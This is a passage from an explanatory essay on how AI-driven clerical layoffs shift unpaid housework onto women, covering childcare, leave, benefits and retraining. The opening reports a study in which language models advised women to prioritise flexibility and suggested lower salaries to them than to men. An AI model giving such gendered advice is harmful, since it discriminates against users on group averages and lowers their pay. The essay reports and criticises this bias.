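A value of 2.32 means that if remote work outranked a given item in half of the answers to men, it would outrank that item in about 70% of the answers to women. The suggested salaries were $5,820 higher for men on average, but the difference ranged from $1,594 to $15,915 depending on the model. In an earlier experiment with 6,000 open-ended queries in which users stated their sex, the difference was $2,408.

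Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults which items they associated with a family's breadwinner and which with its main carer. The items people linked to carers were mostly those the models favoured for women, with a correlation of 0.71.

The models' assumption that women care more about flexibility may be correct on average, but Born and colleagues argue that applying a group average to someone who has revealed nothing about her own wishes is still discrimination. This argument is persuasive because a chatbot can prompt users for their preferences. Born and colleagues also cite evidence that women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms differ less when people see the long-term cost in pay.

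The candidates in the first experiment were managers and consultants, and nobody has yet measured whether users follow the advice. Newer models may behave differently. The direction of the advice still matters for unpaid work, because displaced German mothers already ask for full-time jobs far less often than fathers do. If such advice led Anna to accept 25 hours a week instead of 35, she would do almost two more hours of housework a week at the American rate of 11 minutes per lost paid hour. The low priority for severance pay would hurt anyone who might also lose their next job to AI.

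### Childcare, leave, benefits and retraining

Cheap childcare lets a mother keep more of her pay from a new job. After paying for care, Anna would keep only $155 a week, or about $6 an hour, from her best job offer after the layoff. If the after-school club were free, she would keep $275 a week, or $11 an hour.

Whether cheaper or more available childcare draws mothers into paid work depends on how their children were cared for before. In 1997 Quebec began offering childcare at five Canadian dollars a day. Baker, Gruber and Milligan found in 2008 that the employment of married mothers of young children rose by 7.7 percentage points relative to the rest of Canada. But Havnes and Mogstad found in 2011 that a large expansion of Norwegian childcare in the 1970s barely changed mothers' employment, because families mostly used the new places instead of informal care. Neither result shows what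 happened to mothers' housework.

Childcare subsidies help after a layoff only if the family still qualifies for them. England reserves its full 30 funded hours a week for working parents, who lose the extra hours after a grace period if they stop work. A mother who is laid off could then lose her child's nursery place while she still needs time for interviews. Governments can also subsidise cleaning. Belgium supports households that pay for domestic help, and Hertog and colleagues cite research in which the effect on women's employment varied with their skills.

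Leave reserved for fathers may change who does care work by forming habits. A family loses the weeks if the father does not take them, so he spends time alone with a baby and may keep doing the work he learned. Kotsadam and Finseraas found in 2011 that parents whose child was born just after Norway reserved four weeks for fathers were 50% more likely to share the laundry equally than parents whose child was born just before. But when Sweden reserved a month, Ekberg, Eriksson and Friebel found that fathers took more leave but did not later take on a larger share of caring for sick children. Even a successful reform would take years to affect clerical workers, many of whom already have teenagers or adult children.

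Unemployment benefits reduce the need to save money by cooking and cleaning. Gruber estimated in 1997 that Americans' food spending fell by about 7% when they became unemployed, and would have fallen by 22% without benefits. If Anna were a single mother and her benefit rose from 60% to 80% of her pay, the club and prepared meals would take 32% of her income instead of 43%, and would still be hard to afford.

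Unemployment benefits may also prolong the time at home. In Germany, Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender found in 2012 that each extra month of entitlement lengthened time out of work by only a few days. At that rate, six extra months would add about three weeks, in which an average American wife would do about 20 additional hours of housework. Some estimates from other countries are larger, but the extra unpaid work seems small compared with the income protection. Eligibility rules can matter as much as benefit amounts. Some American states require claimants to be available for full-time work, which excludes a mother who can only work during school hours.

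Retraining can help workers leave a shrinking occupation. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (2005) studied displaced workers in Washington State and estimated that a year of community college raised long-term earnings by about 13% for women and 9% for men. They estimated that technical, mathematical and science courses raised women's earnings by 29%, while other courses added little or nothing. These estimates may overstate the effect of the courses, because people who persist with a difficult course might have earned more anyway. Colleges could run courses during school hours or provide childcare, but there is little direct evidence on whether that helps displaced clerks finish.

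Wage insurance may suit older clerks better than a course. It pays part of the difference when someone accepts a lower wage. An American programme paid half the difference, up to a limit, to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. If Anna qualified and took a 35-hour job at $17 an hour, she would receive $52.50 a week on top of her wages. Hyman, Kovak and Leive found in 2024 that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The programme closed to new groups of workers in 2022, and it never covered jobs lost to software.

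Recent proposals have focused on counting AI layoffs. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large employers to report them to the Labor Department. Better counts would help researchers, but the bill would not provide income, training or childcare to workers who lose their jobs.

### Is more time at home a loss?

Many people would welcome the shift. About 2 million American women in office jobs already choose part-time hours for reasons such as childcare, and college-educated fathers have recently given up paid hours to spend more time on their families. Someone who disliked payroll work and enjoys cooking may be happier after her layoff, so counting all her extra housework as a loss would be a mistake.

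German research partly supports this view. In 2010 Knabe and colleagues reported that unemployed people were less satisfied with their lives than employed people but felt about as good over the course of a day. Unemployed people enjoyed similar activities somewhat less, but spent more of the day on enjoyable ones.

Whether people welcome the extra time for care depends on whether they chose it, their income and their chance of returning to work. A 61-year-old clerk who volunteers for redundancy, with a pension and no mortgage, gains time she wanted. A 38-year-old single mother who does as many extra hours of care has lost her income and cannot afford the help she needs to look for work. Anna, who is somewhere between them, might enjoy collecting her child from school for six months but resent doing it for six years.

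It can be hard to tell whether a choice is free, because people choose among the options they have. A mother who asks for part-time work may love being at home, or she may have compared the cost of childcare with her wage and noticed that her husband never leaves work before six. One test is whether she would make the same choice if childcare were free and his hours were flexible. Even a free choice can turn out badly. If the couple separates after she has spent several happy years at home, she will need a wage again, and her old occupation may have shrunk further by then.
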